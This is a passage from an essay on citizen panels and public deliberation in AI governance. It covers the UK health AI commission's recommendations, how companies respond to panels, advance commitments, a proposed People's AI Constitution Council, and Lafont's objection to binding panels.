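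Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, report that participants largely supported using AI, as long as there were strong safeguards. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* gives their priorities in more detail. The commission published its own recommendations on 10 September 2026, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* summarise. The two sets compare as follows:

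| What workshop participants wanted | What the commission recommended |
|---|---|
| Monitoring after release, and a regulator able to step in | Continuous monitoring, fines and stronger enforcement powers |
| Stricter rules for riskier uses | Rules in proportion to risk, and a new look at devices that manufacturers themselves class as low-risk |
| No worse care for any group | Treating health equity as a critical part of safety and performance |
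| Human oversight, especially of diagnosis | Close supervision of new models, and clear responsibilities for manufacturers, healthcare providers and professionals |
| Tools at least as accurate as the relevant clinician | Staged authorisation, in which a model must show that it is safe and works well in real use |
| Safety before speed | Faster access to new models, with controls on risk at every stage |

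Most of the recommendations fit what participants wanted, but this doesn't show that the workshops produced them. The commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, including doctors and AI companies. In an earlier phase of its research, 65 per cent of respondents wanted more monitoring of products already on the market, so the commission would probably have recommended this even without the workshops.

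Speed is a better test because the participants' wishes about it conflicted with something the government wanted. They saw faster care as a secondary benefit that should come only after accuracy and human oversight were assured. The commission's staged authorisation is meant to give British patients "world-first access" to promising models. Doctors would use a new model on patients, under supervision, while it was still being tested. Participants might have accepted this as a cautious way to gather evidence, or they might have thought it put speed first. The commission could have found out by showing them the proposal before publishing it.

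The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare only gives advice, so the public's influence also depends on what the government decides. The commission (2026) says that a response from across government "will follow separately".

### When the decision-maker is a company

A minister who shelves a panel's report may have to defend the decision to an opposition party, journalists and eventually voters. After Australia held a consensus conference on genetically modified food in 1999, for example, members of parliament cited it in debates. A company's managers, by contrast, answer mainly to its directors and investors. Users can leave in protest, but that is hard for a distressed person who depends on a chatbot.

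Competition can also discourage a company from following a panel's advice. If one company ends hours-long conversations with users who feel hopeless, some of those users will move to a rival that allows such conversations. The company loses customers without making those people any safer. A law would apply to every company, so each could follow the panel's advice without losing users to the others.

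Outsiders also find it harder to check what a company has done. Anyone can read a new law, but a developer can privately change how many points a grader takes off for an intrusive answer. It can also publish a rule that its model does not follow. A panel would need test conversations from before and after the change, preferably chosen by an outside researcher.

Companies sometimes act on a panel's conclusions. Goodin and Dryzek describe eight electricity companies in Texas that held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998 to meet a legal duty to consult their customers. Participants became much more supportive of saving energy and were willing to pay more for renewable power. The companies began to include those preferences in the plans they filed with the state regulator, and they later tended to invest in renewables. In 1999 the state legislature required electricity retailers to get about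 3 per cent of their supply from renewable sources by 2009.

The polls were probably not the only cause, but they gave campaigners evidence for their claim that customers would pay. It was easier for the companies to act on the results than it would be for an AI developer, because a regulator was reviewing their plans and because all customers shared the cost of the renewable power, so it didn't have to come out of profits.

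Without those conditions, companies have responded to panels in different ways. The 1992 Danish panel objected to redesigning farm animals but accepted genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. The biotechnology company Novo Nordisk then reconsidered its research strategy and decided to concentrate on work such as using animals to produce drugs for severe human illnesses. Monsanto, which sold genetically modified seed, sent a representative to the 1999 Australian conference, where he patronised the panel and met a hostile reaction. The company then changed how it communicated with the public, but it is not reported to have changed what it planned to make.

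After its 2025 consultation, OpenAI also adopted only some of the participants' wishes and refused or postponed others. It published some of its reasons, so critics can at least respond to those.

### Committing in advance

The mildest commitment a company could make is to respond to the panel's recommendations. Before the panel meets, the company would promise to answer every recommendation in public by a fixed date, saying whether it accepts, changes or rejects it. Members would then meet again to judge the answers. This would be a small burden on the company and would expose the kind of selective adoption that Font and colleagues found, but the company could still meet the deadline and reject every recommendation.

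Paris has built stronger obligations into its city government. As Chwalisz explains in the collection by Barry and colleagues, the city wrote the role of its permanent citizens' assembly into the council's rules in 2021. Opposition parties could attend every full session, so the assembly's work didn't depend only on the governing party. The council adopted the assembly's bill on homelessness in July 2024 and promised to review progress after a year. The bill still needed the council's approval, but the council could not easily ignore the assembly. A company could put the panel's role in its governing documents and let the panel report directly to the board.

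Aviv Ovadya and colleagues have proposed "democracy levels" to describe how much power an organisation hands over to the public. At the lowest level, a company or government decides alone. Further up, public processes inform its decisions, and higher still they make decisions that bind it. At the highest levels, the public also has power over which questions come up. The framework also covers the quality of the process, since a company could give real power to a badly run panel.

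If a company stated beforehand what level of control a panel would have, it would be harder for the company to present advice as shared control. But the level alone can mislead, because a binding vote on which of two crisis messages to display gives the public less influence than advice on whether to have an alarm, if the company takes that advice seriously.

### A council that chooses constitutions

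Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would choose three constitutions for AI models. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its model on one of the three.

Members would take three months of lessons on AI and then serve for two years. They would choose from constitutions submitted by AI developers, some research organisations, and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 electronic signatures. Their choices would stand for two years unless AI changed so much that a constitution became inadequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, could then recall the Council and suggest amendments. Later Councils could keep, amend or replace earlier choices.

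No developer would have to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up such profitable work. He also thinks large companies and other customers would come to prefer models that met the same standard. Making the standard a condition of federal contracts avoids a weakness of voluntary promises, because the government could withhold a contract from a developer that ignored the Council. It also reduces the competitive penalty, since every company bidding for federal work would face the same condition.

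The first Council would choose among submitted constitutions rather than write its own. Developers already have staff who draft such documents, while a group of suicide survivors would need 100,000 signatures to submit one. If the Council chose the constitutions of the three largest developers, each developer could qualify without changing a word of its own constitution. The Council's decision would be binding, but it might not change how any model behaved.

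The same organisations would also influence the briefing. Experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and CAISI would probably play a central part in writing and checking them. CAISI would also analyse the submissions for missing parts and undue risks, and evaluate models trained on them. Frazier says CAISI would not choose the constitutions. But members who had spent three months with its materials would find it hard to reject its assessment, and a future government could press the agency to favour documents the government liked.

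Frazier presents the proposal as a sketch, and some of these problems have simple remedies. The Council could be allowed to reject every submission or to amend one before adopting it, and critics of the industry could write part of the briefing. A problem that is harder to fix is that a constitution governs how a model answers, so all three constitutions might specify when to suggest a doctor to a hopeless user without specifying whether the company may alert a stranger.

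### Lafont's objection

Arguments for giving a panel binding power often start with an idea from the political scientist Robert Dahl. He imagined a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study an issue for as long as a year. In a passage that Goodin and Dryzek quote, he wrote that its verdict would "represent" the judgment the whole people would reach if they had the best available knowledge.

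In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against making a panel's conclusions binding. She holds that people govern themselves only if they can see reason to accept the rules they live under. A binding panel requires everyone outside it to obey conclusions they had no part in reaching, which she calls blind deference. The problem gets worse when the panel's discussions work well, because members who have changed their minds no longer think like the people they were chosen to resemble.

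Suppose 40 per cent of the public supports the alarm, and support on a panel rises from 40 to 65 per cent after its members hear the evidence. If the panel's vote is binding, the country gets an alarm that most people still oppose. An opponent can't vote the members out, and she can't assume that the evidence would have changed her mind, because it didn't persuade 35 per cent of the panel.

One reply is that people can have good reasons to defer to a panel. It can publish its evidence and reasoning, and people may sensibly trust a group of ordinary citizens with no vested interest. But most people will never read the report, and a reader can't tell which side of the panel she would have joined just because its members resemble her. Lafont would prefer panels to make their case to the public, for example by drawing attention to a neglected problem or challenging a poorly justified policy.

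Supporters of binding panels also point out that people already defer to legislators and courts. But voters can remove legislators, and judges must follow laws that legislators can change. A panel with a narrow task, under a law that parliament could repeal, would be easier to defend on these grounds than one with open-ended power.

British Columbia's method addresses Lafont's objection more directly. The assembly's decision bound the government to hold a referendum, in which the public made the final choice. Voters had to judge the proposal for themselves, with the assembly's reasons to help them. But referendums are slow and expensive, and hardly anyone would want one on every rule for a chatbot.

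Her objection is also weaker when the alternative to a binding panel is a company deciding alone. Users then defer to staff they did not choose, cannot remove and may not resemble. Under a binding panel, most users would still have to accept other people's judgement, but those people would at least have no financial interest in the answer. This is a reason to prefer the panel to the company, but it does not show that the panel should replace a legislature, which can hold public debates and faces voters afterwards.

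Some of a panel's decisions also demand more deference than others. Users can switch off a default they dislike. But if the panel decides to let strangers read messages from people who seem to be in danger, users who disagree can only stop confiding in the chatbot, so the panel has much more to justify to them.
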